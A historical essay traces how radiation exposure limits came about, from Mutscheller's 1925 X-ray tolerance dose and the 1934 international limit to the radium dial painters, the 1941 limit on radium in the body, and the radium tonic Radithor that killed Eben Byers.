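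The committee's recommendations covered working hours, leisure and radium as well as X-rays. Britain's National Physical Laboratory also began voluntary inspections of X-ray installations that year. In the United States, the radiologist George Pfahler urged his colleagues to write their own rules. His proposals included legal protection for radiologists and protection from insurance companies, which supports Serwer's view of what worried the profession.

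### Mutscheller's hundredth

No rule up to 1921 included a safe limit on the radiation a worker could receive. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed one. He set it as a fraction of the skin erythema dose, the amount that just reddens the skin, because that was the only common measure.

Mutscheller calculated how much radiation staff received at several X-ray installations he considered typically good. It was about a hundredth of an erythema dose a month. He concluded that this amount was harmless, without trying to find the smallest dose that caused harm. Because his limit described good practice in 1925, a good clinic could already meet it.

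He assumed 200 working hours a month. At a hundredth of an erythema dose a month, a worker would take 100 months, or 20,000 hours, to accumulate one full dose, which is about eight years of full-time work. The same amount in one sitting would redden a patient's skin, but the worker would have no visible reaction because skin recovers between small exposures.

The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert arrived at a limit of 0.1 erythema doses a year, close to Mutscheller's, which comes to 0.12. Their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it appears if both men were asking how much radiation people could receive without visible injury.

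### Why a limit needed a unit

A hospital that wanted to obey Mutscheller's limit in 1925 would have to measure the radiation where its staff stood and compare it with the amount that reddens skin. That amount varies with the person, the penetrating power of the rays and the speed of the treatment, and the reddening may take days to appear. Some laboratories gave workers a piece of dental film to carry and took dark film as a sign of too much exposure, but they could not easily compare films to tell which laboratory was safer, or by how much.

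X-rays ionise air, which leaves electric charge that an instrument can collect and count. This gave radiologists a better way to measure exposure, because the reading does not vary from person to person. In 1928 the international radiology congress in Stockholm adopted the roentgen, the exposure that produces one electrostatic unit of charge in 0.00129 grams of air, or about a cubic centimetre.

Demand for a unit came largely from treating patients. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) describes how American radiologists began pressing for measurement standards in about 1925, as powerful new machines for treating deep tumours came into use. The US National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, gave the work to Taylor, a 25-year-old physicist who had almost no experience of measuring radiation doses and worked in a poorly equipped laboratory. In June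 1931 he and Walter Binks made the first direct comparison of the American and British X-ray standards, which checked whether a roentgen was the same in both countries.

The Stockholm congress also set up the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, the forerunner of today's international commission. Its first recommendations, three and a half pages long, drew on the British report of 1921. Staff were to work no more than seven hours a day and five days a week, take at least a month's holiday a year and spend their days off outdoors. X-ray rooms were to have windows and preferably light colours. Malone calls this the profession's reasonable self-interest and notes that the document mentions patients once.

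There was still no numerical limit on exposure. The committee relied on a test much like Rollins's. In the dark, a person with well-rested eyes should see no noticeable glow from a fluorescent screen at the operator's usual position.

The committee specified thicknesses of lead based on voltage alone, from 1 mm for tubes of up to 75 kilovolts to 5 mm at 225 kilovolts. In the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931), the German radiologist Hermann Wintz objected that ten times the current produces ten times the radiation behind the same lead. He also cited measurements by two German colleagues of an 80-kilovolt tube behind a millimetre of lead. At 30 cm, the radiation that came through was forty times the permissible level.

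With a unit and a limit, Wintz could calculate how much lead and distance each room needed. For a 200-kilovolt tube running at 10 milliamps, a person two metres away needed 3.6 mm of lead. If the lead was only 2 mm thick, the safe distance was about eight metres.

### From 600 roentgens to 0.2 a day

Converting Mutscheller's fraction into roentgens required a figure for the erythema dose. A survey of clinics in the 1920s had produced an average of 550 German units, which Wintz converted to roughly 600 roentgens. The rest is division:

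- One hundredth of 600 roentgens is 6 roentgens a month.
- Six roentgens spread over 30 days is 0.2 roentgens a day.

In 1934 the international committee adopted 0.2 roentgens a day, or 1 roentgen a week, as its tolerance dose, the exposure it thought harmless. This was the first international numerical limit for X-rays, 38 years after Daniel's report. Meinhold presents the new unit as the reason for the limit, and no new injury seems to have prompted it. The committee also had little new evidence of safety, and it took its figure from Mutscheller, converting it to roentgens and rounding it.

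The committee did not say where to measure. A body scatters some X-rays back towards their source, so the skin receives more than an instrument would record in empty air at the same spot. According to the National Bureau of Standards' 1954 handbook, *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, the British measured at the skin and the Americans in air. American experts thought 0.2 in air was too high, and the generally accepted American value from 1936 to 1948 was 0.1. Because the measurements were taken differently, the two limits were quite close despite the factor of two between them.

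Taylor had suggested the lower figure because of the uncertainty. His colleague Gioacchino Failla agreed, but said that people who handled radium would need an allowance of 5 roentgens a day for their fingers. The American committee accepted both proposals. The limit for the fingers was fifty times the limit for the body, apparently because the work could not be done otherwise.

The limit for workers is now 20 millisieverts (the modern unit of radiation dose) a year, about 35 times lower than Mutscheller's. His limit was 6 roentgens a month, or 72 a year. A roentgen of X-rays gives soft tissue a dose of roughly 10 millisieverts, so his limit was equivalent to about 700 millisieverts a year.

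| Limit for workers | Approximate dose per year, in millisieverts |
|---|---|
| Mutscheller's proposal, 1925 | 700 |
| International limit, 1934 | 600 |
| International limit, 1951 | 150 |
| International limit, 1959 | 50 |
| International limit, 1991 | 20 |

Lambert gives the first figure and Malone the others. The 1934 figure assumes 300 working days a year. Someone who kept to 1 roentgen a week would have received about 500.

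### Why the limits missed cancer

X-ray cancer had been reported since 1902, and Wintz discussed it in 1931, so Lambert goes a little too far in saying that the people who set the early limits were unaware of delayed cancer. Wintz described workers whose blood changed first and whose skin broke down only after years of larger doses. Some of them developed cancer. He seems to have regarded cancer as the last stage of an injury whose earlier stages doctors could detect. If that were true, a limit that prevented visible damage would also prevent cancer.

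Wintz defined a harmless dose as one that caused no change doctors could detect by the methods then available. By this test he called a yearly exposure of about 12% of an erythema dose "harmless with absolute certainty", and thought that ten times as much would probably be harmless too. Part of his evidence was a published case of someone who had received 0.007 of an erythema dose every day for six years without ill effects. That is about 4 roentgens a day, twenty times the 1934 limit. But most cancers take longer than six years to appear after exposure, so one person's good health over that period is very weak evidence that a dose is safe for life.

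He also relied on the body's ability to adapt. When he spread an erythema dose over five days, the effect on the skin was about 35% weaker than when he gave it at once. The result is good evidence about burns, but it does not show that the small exposures of a working lifetime leave no lasting damage to DNA.

In the 1940s, American experts began to lose confidence in the limit of 0.1 roentgens a day. Workers who had stayed within it showed no harm, but nobody had followed them for long enough to be sure. Large experiments on mice and rats suggested that the margin of safety was smaller than people had assumed. Geneticists also wanted a lower limit, because a growing share of the population was being exposed. In 1948 an American subcommittee decided to cut the limit to 0.3 roentgens a week for the blood-forming organs. At a meeting in Canada the following year, American, British and Canadian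 experts concluded that any exposure might carry some risk, so the question became how much risk was acceptable.

By 1934, more than 200 radiologists were thought to have died of radiation-induced cancers. A memorial in Hamburg to the victims of X-rays and radium listed 169 names when it opened in 1936.

### From advice to law

All these limits were voluntary, and they did not cover patients because the committee left medical exposure to the doctor's judgement. They also did little for workers who swallowed radium or customers who had their feet X-rayed in shoe shops.

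In 1957 the British government issued a code of practice for people exposed to radiation. It came from the Prime Minister's office, and Malone suggests this may have been because no department considered the subject its responsibility. The code was only guidance. According to Lambert, the first legal regulation in Britain was the Ionising Radiations Regulations of 1961, 65 years after the first warning and 27 years after the first international limit. Separate regulations for medical uses of radiation followed in 1988.

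## Radium paint and the limit on radium in the body, 1913 to 1941

The X-ray limits of the 1920s and 1930s applied to radiation from outside the body, but the women who painted watch dials with radium swallowed some of it, and it stayed in their bodies after they left work. Nobody set an official limit on how much radium a worker's body could hold until 1941, 28 years after radium watches first sold in significant numbers in the United States.

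### Luminous paint and the people who applied it

Zinc sulphide gives off a tiny flash when an alpha particle hits it. Radium emits alpha particles constantly, so a mixture of the two glows in the dark without a battery. According to Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, the main factory, in Orange, New Jersey, mixed about a milligram of radium with every 30 or 40 grams of zinc sulphide. From 1919 it also used mesothorium, a cheaper and shorter-lived form of radium.

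Sharpe, in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*, dates an early radium-based luminous material to 1902. The business began in earnest in 1913, when Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor in New York, developed a radium paint and sold about 2,000 watches with it. He co-founded the firm that became the U.S. Radium Corporation in 1921. The First World War brought orders for ships' instruments and cockpits. The company also sold Undark, a $3 kit for painting things at home. According to Rowland's review of the radium cases for Argonne National Laboratory, American makers had produced more than a million luminous watches and clocks by 1920. Judged by sales, 1920 is a fair date for mass adoption, though a million may still have been a small share of all the timepieces in use.

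The painters were a much smaller group. The Orange factory employed up to 250 young women at its peak. Its main rival, the Radium Dial Company in Illinois, had employed about 1,000 by 1925. Federal labour investigators estimated in 1929 that fewer than 2,000 people had ever done the work. That was probably too low, since the physicist Robley Evans, who studied the painters for decades, thought at least 2,000 people had worked in the trade before 1926 alone. Researchers eventually identified 4,133 workers from all periods, including some who never painted, and 88% of the total were women.

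### How the paint got into bone

Watch numerals are small, so the workers who painted them with radium paint needed brushes with a fine point. A wet brush soon lost its point, and the painters restored it by drawing the bristles between their lips, a method their employers encouraged. Some of the painters were as young as 15.

Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist at Columbia University whom U.S. Radium had hired, estimated how much paint the painters might have swallowed. He collected a week's cloths from a factory where the painters pointed their brushes on cloths. He concluded that a woman who pointed her brush with her lips could swallow 500 milligrams of paint a day, out of the 10 grams she used. That much paint would contain 2.5 micrograms of radium by a federal investigator's figure for its strength, and about five times as much or more by the recipe from Orange.

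As with other swallowed radium, about a fifth of it reaches the blood, which researchers at MIT checked in the 1960s by feeding elderly volunteers mock dial paint. The lower estimate then works out as follows:

- A painter swallows 2.5 micrograms a day and absorbs a fifth of it, or 0.5 micrograms.
- Over 250 working days, 125 micrograms enter her blood.

Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, so the body builds some of it into bone and excretes the rest, quickly at first and then very slowly. Researchers measured the loss in psychiatric patients at Elgin State Hospital in Illinois, whom doctors had injected with radium as a treatment. The fraction left after *t* days was roughly 0.54 × *t*^−0.52, which is 2.5% after a year and 0.5% after 20 years. A single dose of 125 micrograms to the blood would leave about 3 micrograms in the body after a year and 0.7 after 20 years, which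 is still seven times the limit set in 1941.

### What the laboratories knew and did not measure

Physicists who handled radium knew that it could burn them. The National Bureau of Standards calibrated nearly all the radium sold in the United States, and its staff protected themselves with forceps, lead screens and distance. Noah Dorsey, who ran its radium section, still burned his hands badly over six and a half years. In 1922 the US Public Health Service began an 18-month study of twelve of the Bureau's radium workers. Doctors took blood counts and fixed dental film to different parts of the workers' bodies. The film showed that their foreheads were receiving large doses. The doctors also found that some tubes leaked radon, the radioactive gas that radium produces as it decays, and recommended electric fans. They suspected damage to the bone marrow, but as Coursey points out, they did not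 connect this suspicion with radium's resemblance to calcium, which would have led them to look for radium in the bones.

U.S. Radium had the instruments to detect radium in its workers. It was extracting so much radium at Orange that nobody could make delicate measurements there, so in 1920 it set up a separate laboratory 1.2 km away. Von Sochocky was so contaminated that he had to correct any reading he took for the radiation from his own body. The company treated both as measurement problems. Radium cost about $100,000 a gram, so buyers wanted to know how much was in a tube to within 5%, but no customer was paying the company to measure the radium in its painters.

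Many doctors also thought that swallowing radium was good for people. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. By then, companies had sold the public hundreds of thousands of bottles of radium water. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised U.S. Radium, had taken radium by mouth to see how fast his body passed it in urine.

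### The first cases, 1924 to 1925

Grace Fryer, who painted dials at Orange from 1917 to 1920, went to the New York dentist Theodor Blum in 1924 with severe dental trouble and a wasting jaw. That year Blum published the first warning, a report of a diseased jaw in a dial painter, 11 years after von Sochocky's first sales. Lambert says Blum blamed phosphorus, while Coursey says he immediately suspected Fryer's habit of pointing the brush with her lips. Both may be right, since Blum could have blamed the paint without knowing which ingredient was at fault.

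The company president's account, in a June 1928 letter that Argonne National Laboratory reprints, begins in early 1924, when a dental firm reported suspected phosphorus poisoning. The company brought in Cecil Drinker, an industrial hygienist at Harvard, who reported on 3 June 1924 that he could find no direct cause but suspected radium. He and his colleagues published their findings in 1925, after the company had asked for a delay because of litigation. In May 1925 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, described 5 dead and 12 living painters with stubborn infections of the jaw. The New Jersey Consumers' League had alerted him to the cases.

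Harrison Martland, the medical examiner for Essex County, New Jersey, supplied the physical proof with an electroscope, a metal box containing a strip of gold leaf that stands out from its support when charged. Radiation makes the air in the box conduct, so the charge leaks away and the leaf drifts back. The operator times the drift with and without the sample, and the difference is a measure of the sample's radiation.

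In June 1925, after U.S. Radium's chemist Edwin Leman died of anaemia, Martland and von Sochocky found radium in several of his organs. They then devised two tests for living patients. In one, they held an electroscope 46 cm above the patient's chest to detect gamma rays. In the other, they passed the patient's breath through the instrument to detect radon, which the blood carries to the lungs if there is radium in the body. They tried both tests on the painter Sarah Maillefer on 16 June. She died two days later, and Martland reduced samples of her bones to ash to estimate the radium in them.

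Martland's explanation of the disease was only partly right at first. He thought that the jaws decayed because specks of paint on the gums stimulated the mouth's bacteria. He was still well ahead of Flinn, who concluded in a 1926 paper that dial painting carried no industrial hazard. Flinn changed his mind after examining a Connecticut painter who had broken her thigh bone by tripping, without falling. She had about 100 micrograms of radium in her body, and by 1928 Flinn accepted that "radioactive material is at the bottom of the trouble". By 1931 Martland had reported bone cancer in 5 of the 18 Orange workers known to have died.

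Not all of the 18 had swallowed much radium. In 1969 researchers exhumed one who had died in 1922 and found almost none. Rowland suspects that gamma rays from the stocks of radium in the building caused that worker's anaemia. If so, radiation endangered workers at the Orange factory from outside the body as well as from inside it.

### The lawsuit and the test from three feet

In May 1927 the lawyer Raymond Berry sued U.S. Radium for Fryer and four other former painters. Two of the five were sisters of Mollie Maggia, a painter who died in 1922, and Berry persuaded the family to allow an exhumation. In October 1927 pathologists took samples from her body, and the chemists Alexander Gettler and Ralph Muller found radium in all of the bones and organs they tested. They estimated the total at 48.4 micrograms, nearly 500 times the later limit, with 99% of it in her skeleton. Coursey thinks three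 significant figures were too many, because they had measured only about 22% of the body by weight and calculated the rest. An error of a factor of two would not have changed the conclusion.

Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked for both the Bureau of Standards and U.S. Radium, tested the five living women in November 1927. Each woman breathed into an electroscope through bottles and glass wool that removed moisture and dust. After about five minutes, the electroscope's leaf was drifting at least twice as fast as normal in every case. At the hearing in April 1928, the company's lawyer got Hughes to agree that she was a housewife with small children who had not worked in a laboratory for five years. When he pressed her for the amount of radioactivity, she said the test was qualitative, but eventually offered a "thousandth of a millimicrogram", which sounded like almost nothing. A precise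 figure would have helped her only a little, because nobody had yet decided what amount was unsafe.

On 22 April, the Sunday before the hearing, Flinn, Schlundt and Howard Barker, a U.S. Radium vice president, had tested the women for the company. Flinn held the electroscope two to three feet (0.6 to 0.9 metres) from the women, with a table screening part of their bodies, and found no radium. Because radiation weakens with the square of the distance, the signal would have been about 56% of its strength at Martland's 18 inches when measured at two feet, and 25% at three feet, not counting what the table absorbed. Coursey believes Flinn chose the distance so that he would find nothing.

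Other tests give good evidence that the company's result was wrong. Gettler and Hughes examined the women at about the same time and found radioactivity in at least one. Hughes then coated screens with pure zinc sulphide, the ingredient that made the paint glow, and checked in the dark that they gave off no light of their own. Each of the five women breathed on a screen under a microscope, and flashes appeared each time. In November 1928 Schlundt and Barker tested the women again, this time with Gioacchino Failla of New York's Memorial Hospital, who declared all five radioactive.

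By then the case was over. The company had asked for a postponement because its experts would be abroad in the summer, and newspapers accused it of waiting for the women to die. The two sides settled on 4 June 1928, with federal judge William Clark as mediator. The women received substantial sums, and the company admitted no liability. Berry later pointed out that Clark had a financial interest in the company.

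The company president still claimed a "perfect defense" in his letter two weeks later, partly because the time allowed for suing had run out. Time limits like this are a severe obstacle for anyone whose disease develops slowly. Fryer had stopped painting in 1920, consulted Blum in 1924 and sued in 1927. New Jersey law also gave no compensation for occupational diseases not previously recognised. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on what the company owed its painters. Berry and Hughes won another settlement in 1930, worth about $8,000 judging by Hughes's 10% share. In that settlement, Berry agreed not to represent any more dial painters against the company.

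### The conference and the Public Health Service study

The publicity reached the federal government. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial disease, pressed the Public Health Service to act, and on 20 December 1928 it held a one-day voluntary conference. Leaders of radium companies attended, as did Martland, Flinn and Hamilton. One committee was to draft protective practices and another was to consider rules for the workforce. The service was reluctant to confront a lucrative industry, and the committees' work disappointed the public health campaigners.

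The conference did lead to a proper survey of the industry. From June 1929 to March 1930, the service's physicists and doctors examined hundreds of dial painters, other radium workers and unexposed people. They divided the workers into those who had started before 1 January 1927, many of whom had probably pointed their brushes with their lips, and those who had started later. Each person sat at a specially built table with an electroscope fixed at its edge, which kept anyone from manipulating the distance as Flinn had. Failla had calibrated the setup by placing known amounts of radon inside a corpse. An individual reading could easily be wrong by 0.3 micrograms, and some unexposed people had readings as high as 0.8 micrograms.

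The highest body burden was 11.3 micrograms among the early workers and 3.5 among the later ones, so the danger had not ended with the old method of pointing brushes. Inhaled dust alone probably cannot account for the later figure. A survey of dial-painting plants published in 1933 estimated that the air a worker breathed in a day contained about 0.0026 micrograms of radium, a thousandth of what a painter might once have swallowed. At that rate, a worker who retained all of it would need more than five working years to reach 3.5 micrograms, and none of the later workers had been in the trade for much more than three. Dustier workrooms may explain some of the gap, but it seems likely that some painters were still swallowing paint.

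The service published its 16 findings and 28 recommendations in September 1933, nearly five years after the conference. The recommendations were meant to reduce the hazards of dial painting, but employers did not have to follow them.

### When painters stopped using their lips

The dates for the end of lip-pointing vary because they refer to different things. U.S. Radium's president wrote that the company gave "absolute instructions" against the practice in 1924. In 1925 an officer of Radium Dial told a federal investigator that stopping the workers was practically impossible. Coursey considers the practice to have effectively ended after 1926, and Evans also gave 1926 as the year. Toohey, in *The Saga of the Radium Dial Painters*, says that the US Department of Labor forbade it in 1929. "Forbade" may be too strong, because Argonne National Laboratory describes the department's publication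 of that year as guidelines. The publication also listed 23 deaths and suggested banning the manufacture of radium dials, which did not happen.

The best date for the change in habits is therefore about 1926, two years after Blum's report and 15 years before the numerical limit. The Argonne review records no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the dial-painting industry after 1925. Better working methods, and perhaps the fear spread by newspapers, prevented most of the harm before anyone knew how much radium was safe.

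### Evans and the measurement of living people

Setting a limit on radium in the body required a way to measure it in living people. Martland and Hughes could detect radium in a woman's body, and the Public Health Service could roughly estimate the amount if it was large. Evans made the measurement accurate. According to ORAU's *Robley Evans*, he took up the subject as a student in California in the early 1930s, when the Los Angeles health department needed technical help with radium medicines.

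At MIT in 1937, Evans replaced the electroscope with a small radiation-counting tube 10 to 100 times as sensitive. He had the patient lie bent into an arc, so that every part of the body was about a metre from the detector. This dealt with the problem Flinn had exploited, because radium in the feet now affected the reading as much as radium in the chest. He also took readings with a known source behind the patient to measure how much radiation the flesh absorbed. One woman who had painted dials from 1922 to 1929 still had 9.7 micrograms of radium in her body seven years later, plus or minus 0.5.

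The gamma rays that Evans counted come from substances that radon turns into, so they miss any radon the patient has breathed out. He therefore measured the breath as well and added the two together. For routine checks on workers, a breath sample alone was good enough. Evans (1960), in *Radium and Mesothorium Poisoning and Dosimetry and Instrumentation Techniques in Applied Radioactivity*, gives the assumptions behind the conversion, which are that a person exhales 55% of the radon and breathes 6.5 litres of air a minute. For 0.1 micrograms of radium, the arithmetic is:

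- About 3,700 radium atoms decay each second, and each leaves an atom of radon.
- The person exhales 55% of these, or about 122,000 radon atoms a minute, which is 19,000 in each litre of breath.
- An atom of radon has about a two-in-a-million chance of decaying in any second, so a litre of breath produces one decay roughly every 25 seconds.

That is very close to one micro-microcurie per litre, the figure that the 1941 limit used.

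### How nine men chose 0.1 micrograms

The immediate reason for a limit was rearmament. The armed forces wanted luminous markings on their equipment, and factories were expanding and hiring many new painters. Captain Charles Stephenson of the US Navy pressed the National Bureau of Standards to take charge. The Bureau's existing handbook, *Radium Protection* (1938), was for hospitals, where the main danger was radiation from outside the body.

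The new committee had nine members, including Evans, Martland, Failla, Flinn and Stephenson. One member represented U.S. Radium and another the Radium Chemical Company, a major paint supplier. The committee had reliable measurements of 27 people who had carried radium for years. Seven had 0.5 micrograms or less and no symptoms. The other 20 had between 1.2 and 23 micrograms, and all had symptoms. The committee set the limit at 0.1 micrograms, a fifth of the highest amount in a person without symptoms and a twelfth of the lowest amount in a person with them.

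The real safety margin was wider, because the 27 people had already lost most of their radium by the time Evans measured them. By the Elgin formula, someone with 0.5 micrograms after 20 years would have had about 2.4 micrograms one year after absorbing it. The committee's limit applied from the start, so a new painter had to change jobs at 0.1 micrograms even if she had absorbed the radium a month earlier. The extra margin is a factor of 10 to 100.

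The committee members also asked themselves what level would leave them perfectly comfortable if their own wives and daughters were carrying the radium. All nine agreed on 0.1 micrograms, according to Coursey, but they left this reasoning out of the published handbook. It was a sensible question for a committee with only 27 cases, and better than Mutscheller's method for X-rays, which had been to ask what good clinics already achieved. A 1936 paper had discussed limits of 1 and 10 micrograms. By the committee's own evidence, 10 would have permitted serious injury.

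The National Bureau of Standards' *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* appeared on 2 May 1941, 17 years after Blum's report and 21 years after mass adoption. Lack of knowledge explains part of the delay, since Evans's best measurements dated only from 1937, but the rest is harder to excuse on those grounds. The industry had shrunk after the scandal, the surviving painters had safer habits, and nobody with enough influence was asking for a numerical limit until the Navy needed dials. The committee's preface mentions no new injuries in recent years.

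The handbook called for a breath test of every applicant and regular tests afterwards. Employers were to tell applicants about all the known dangers before hiring them. Painters could not point a brush with their lips or fingers, and manufacturers were to make the adhesive taste unpleasant to discourage painters from using their lips. Supervisors were to check workers' hands under an argon lamp, which made stray paint visible. The committee had set separate limits for radium in the body, radon in the air and gamma rays, but painters were exposed to all three at once, so it warned employers to stay well below each limit.

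These were recommendations from a measurement laboratory and did not have the force of law, but they seem to have worked. The painters hired during the war showed no rise in the amount of radium in their bodies.

### Does 0.1 micrograms do any harm?

The radium limit soon became the basis for a limit on plutonium, another alpha emitter that settles in bone. According to the Nuclear Museum, the chemist Glenn Seaborg thought of the dial painters while working on plutonium and insisted on precautions. Nobody had human data on plutonium, so scientists derived its limit from radium's. Toohey explains that plutonium releases a little under half as much alpha energy per decay as radium and its products, which would allow twice as much of it. But plutonium stays on the surface of the bone, where it does about five times the damage. Doubling radium's limit of 0.1 microcuries and dividing by five gave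 a plutonium limit of 0.04 microcuries. Any mistake in the radium limit would therefore carry over to plutonium.

According to DOE, the US energy department, Evans judged in 1941 that there was a level of radium below which nobody would get cancer, and that 0.1 micrograms was safely under it. He later described the limit as suitable even for large populations. Gofman and Tamplin were scientists at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California. In *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans* (1969), they argued to a US Senate subcommittee, on statistical grounds, that his data could not support this.

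Gofman and Tamplin began with the 40 people in Evans's series who carried between 1 and 10 micrograms of radium, 14 of whom had developed cancer. If the risk is proportional to the amount of radium, that comes to about 6.4 cancers per 100 people for each microgram. They then combined Evans's cases with a similar series from Chicago. In the combined series, 182 people carried between 0.01 and 0.1 micrograms, and none of them had cancer. Proportional risk would predict only 0.63 cancers in that group. Gofman and Tamplin put the chance of seeing none at 37%, but it is 53% by the standard formula for rare events. Because proportional risk would produce no cancers about half the time, finding none is no evidence that such small amounts are harmless.

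They were right about that, but later data make proportional risk look unlikely too. Toohey gives the number of bone tumours by the amount of radium a person originally took in. (A microgram of radium is about a microcurie.)

| Radium taken in (microcuries) | People | People with bone tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 | 644 | 0 |
| 100–249 | 27 | 2 |
| 250–499 | 32 | 9 |
| 500–999 | 18 | 8 |
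| 1,000–2,499 | 22 | 15 |
| 2,500 or more | 16 | 4 |

If each of the 644 people in the first row had taken in 10 microcuries, scaling down in proportion from the 250–499 group would predict about five tumours among them, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. If the risk instead rises with the square of the intake, the prediction falls to about an eighth of a tumour. Rowland finds that the square or the cube describes the data best. Either curve makes the risk from a small amount extremely low but not zero, so the table cannot distinguish a true threshold from a very small risk.

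Evans also made a weaker claim, that there was a "practical threshold". Smaller doses would take longer to cause a tumour, so below a certain dose a person would die of something else first. Rowland plotted the time each bone cancer took to appear against the amount of radium taken in, and found no support for this.

All of these counts are also skewed towards women who lived longer, because researchers measured most of the painters decades after they had stopped work. Toohey compares 759 women whose radium was measured with 476 whose radium was not, nearly all from the early years of the trade. Deaths from causes other than radium tumours were 39% below the expected number in the measured group and 76% above it in the unmeasured group. Some women whose measurements might have settled the argument probably died before anyone thought of testing them.

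## Radium tonics and X-ray hair removal sold to the public, 1914 to the 1940s

Some Americans bought radium by the bottle as medicine, unlike the dial painters, who swallowed it by accident. *Substance of the sun*, a history of American radium medicines, puts the number of buyers in the 1920s at hundreds of thousands. That is well short of mass adoption in a country of about 120 million people, so the delays in this section are counted from the first sale or first warning.

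### Officials worried that the water was too weak

The early federal concern was that radioactive waters contained too little radioactivity. Many natural springs contain radon, and bottlers sold the water for its supposed healing power. *Topics of Public Interest* (1913), a medical journal's news column, reported a warning from the US Department of Agriculture that bottled spring water loses half its radioactivity in four days and 90% in twelve. The department was already keeping out foreign waters that lacked the radioactivity their sellers claimed. A seller could keep the water radioactive by dissolving radium in it, because radium keeps producing radon.

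The American Medical Association accepted radium solutions for internal use in 1914. Its acceptance had no legal force, but it was useful in advertising. A May 1915 advertisement for radium preparations, reprinted by Argonne National Laboratory, includes the association's statement. According to *Radium City* (Lubenau and Landa, 2019), a history of Standard Chemical of Pittsburgh, the main American producer, the company sold most of its radium in Europe until the war cut demand there in 1914. It then worked harder to find customers among American doctors.

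Frederick Proescher, who directed the company's research laboratory, had injected 34 people with radium. He reported in 1913 and 1914 that patients tolerated up to 1,000 microcuries well, and he put the lethal dose at 60,000. His reports came far too soon after the injections for any bone cancers to have appeared.

Many doctors believed in radium enough to take it themselves. Findley John, a Midwestern physician, gave hundreds of patients 100 to 300 microcuries each and said he had taken about 1,000 himself. Researchers later traced 29 of his patients, and six had developed cancers of the kinds radium causes. The researchers had found some of the 29 because of their symptoms, so the cancer rate among all his patients was probably lower.

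Sources usually say the association withdrew its approval in 1932, 18 years after granting it and eight years after Blum reported a diseased jaw in a dial painter. TIME reported in April 1932 that the association's drug council had withdrawn approval of devices for making water radioactive. These devices added short-lived radon, so that decision may have been separate from the one on dissolved radium.

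### Radithor

William J. A. Bailey, who had no scientific or medical degree, sold the best-known radium tonic, Radithor, from 1925 until about 1930. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* reports that he left Harvard after three semesters and later went to prison over a scheme that took some 1,500 orders for cars when his factory was an abandoned sawmill with one box of tools.

Each half-ounce bottle of Radithor cost a dollar and contained distilled water with at least one microcurie each of radium and mesothorium, a shorter-lived form of radium. Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle contained less, and nobody did. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that he bought the concentrate from U.S. Radium, the dial painters' employer, and only added water. ORAU, following later research by Roger Macklis, names a different New Jersey supplier.

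Bailey's booklet listed about 160 conditions that radioactive water could supposedly relieve, from leukaemia to wrinkles. It described gamma rays as penetrating and destructive, and alpha rays as neither. That is largely true when radium is outside the body, but alpha rays are dangerous when it is swallowed. The commission also accused Bailey of writing pamphlets and publishing them under doctors' names.

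He sold about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. Thirty bottles made a month's supply, and even that was too much by the standard of 1941:

- Thirty bottles contain 30 microcuries of ordinary radium, leaving out the mesothorium.
- About a fifth, or 6 microcuries, reaches the blood.
- By the formula from the Elgin hospital patients, about 0.15 microcuries remain after a year, one and a half times the 1941 limit.

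However, bone cancer seems to be rare in people who have absorbed less than about 100 microcuries. Counting both kinds of radium equally, a customer would need to drink about 250 bottles to absorb that much, so at most 1,600 people could have reached that level from 400,000 bottles. This may be one reason so few deaths can be traced to Radithor. Another is that hardly anyone looked for them. Argonne's files list only a little over 80 people who drank Radithor, including Bailey, who died of bladder cancer in 1949.

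### Eben Byers

Eben Byers chaired a Pittsburgh iron pipe company and had won the US amateur golf championship in 1906. In 1927 he hurt his arm falling out of a train berth on the way home from a football game, and his physiotherapist, Charles Moyar, prescribed Radithor. Byers began drinking it that December and averaged three bottles a day for two years, according to ORAU. His arm felt better, and he sent cases of Radithor to friends and gave some to a horse.

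Byers stopped taking the radium tonic in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out. TIME dates his jaw pains and severe headaches to about the autumn of that year. Joseph Steiner, a New York X-ray specialist, recognised radium poisoning because he had seen several of the dial painters. Surgeons removed most of both jaws. Byers died on 31 March 1932, aged 51, with a decayed jaw, an abscess in the brain, anaemia and pneumonia.

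Estimates of how much Byers drank start at 1,000 bottles. In 1965 researchers exhumed him and calculated that 349 microcuries of radium and 600 of mesothorium had entered his blood. Only part of what he swallowed would have reached it, so he must have swallowed nearly 5,000 microcuries. That is about 2,400 bottles at the strength Bailey guaranteed, or fewer if the bottles were stronger. Three bottles a day for two years would come to about 2,200.

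In total, 949 microcuries entered his blood, just under the amount that Proescher had said patients tolerated well and about a sixtieth of Proescher's lethal dose.

The news did not persuade everyone. Moyar blamed Byers's death on blood diseases that had caused gout, and said he had drunk as much radium water himself. Mayor James Walker of New York used a device that added radon to his drinking water three times a day, and told reporters, "I won't stop using it."

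### What the Federal Trade Commission could forbid

The Federal Trade Commission enforced a 1914 law against unfair methods of competition. A company that deceived its customers took trade from honest rivals, so the commission could order it to stop making false claims. This let the commission act against radium sellers quite early. Its case against the Aaban Radium Company (1929) began with a complaint in December 1922, before Blum had reported on his patient's jaw, and ended with a modified order in June 1928. Its case against the American Radium Products Company (1933) began on 30 January 1930.

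Six days later, on 5 February, the commission filed its complaint against Bailey. It challenged his claims of cures and described alpha rays from swallowed radium as "destructive and poisonous". Bailey contested the case for a year and a half. In September 1931 the commission's lawyer, Robert Winn, interviewed Byers at his house on Long Island and found him hardly able to speak. Bailey stopped contesting it on 29 September, and the commission issued its order on 19 December.

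The order barred Bailey from claiming that Radithor was harmless, that it relieved any of the listed conditions or that he made it in a laboratory. He could still sell it, so Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers* is wrong to say that the commission prohibited Radithor's marketing. In any case, Bailey's company seems to have closed in 1930 or early 1931, which he later blamed on the Depression. He went on to run three more companies that sold radioactive products, but none lasted long.

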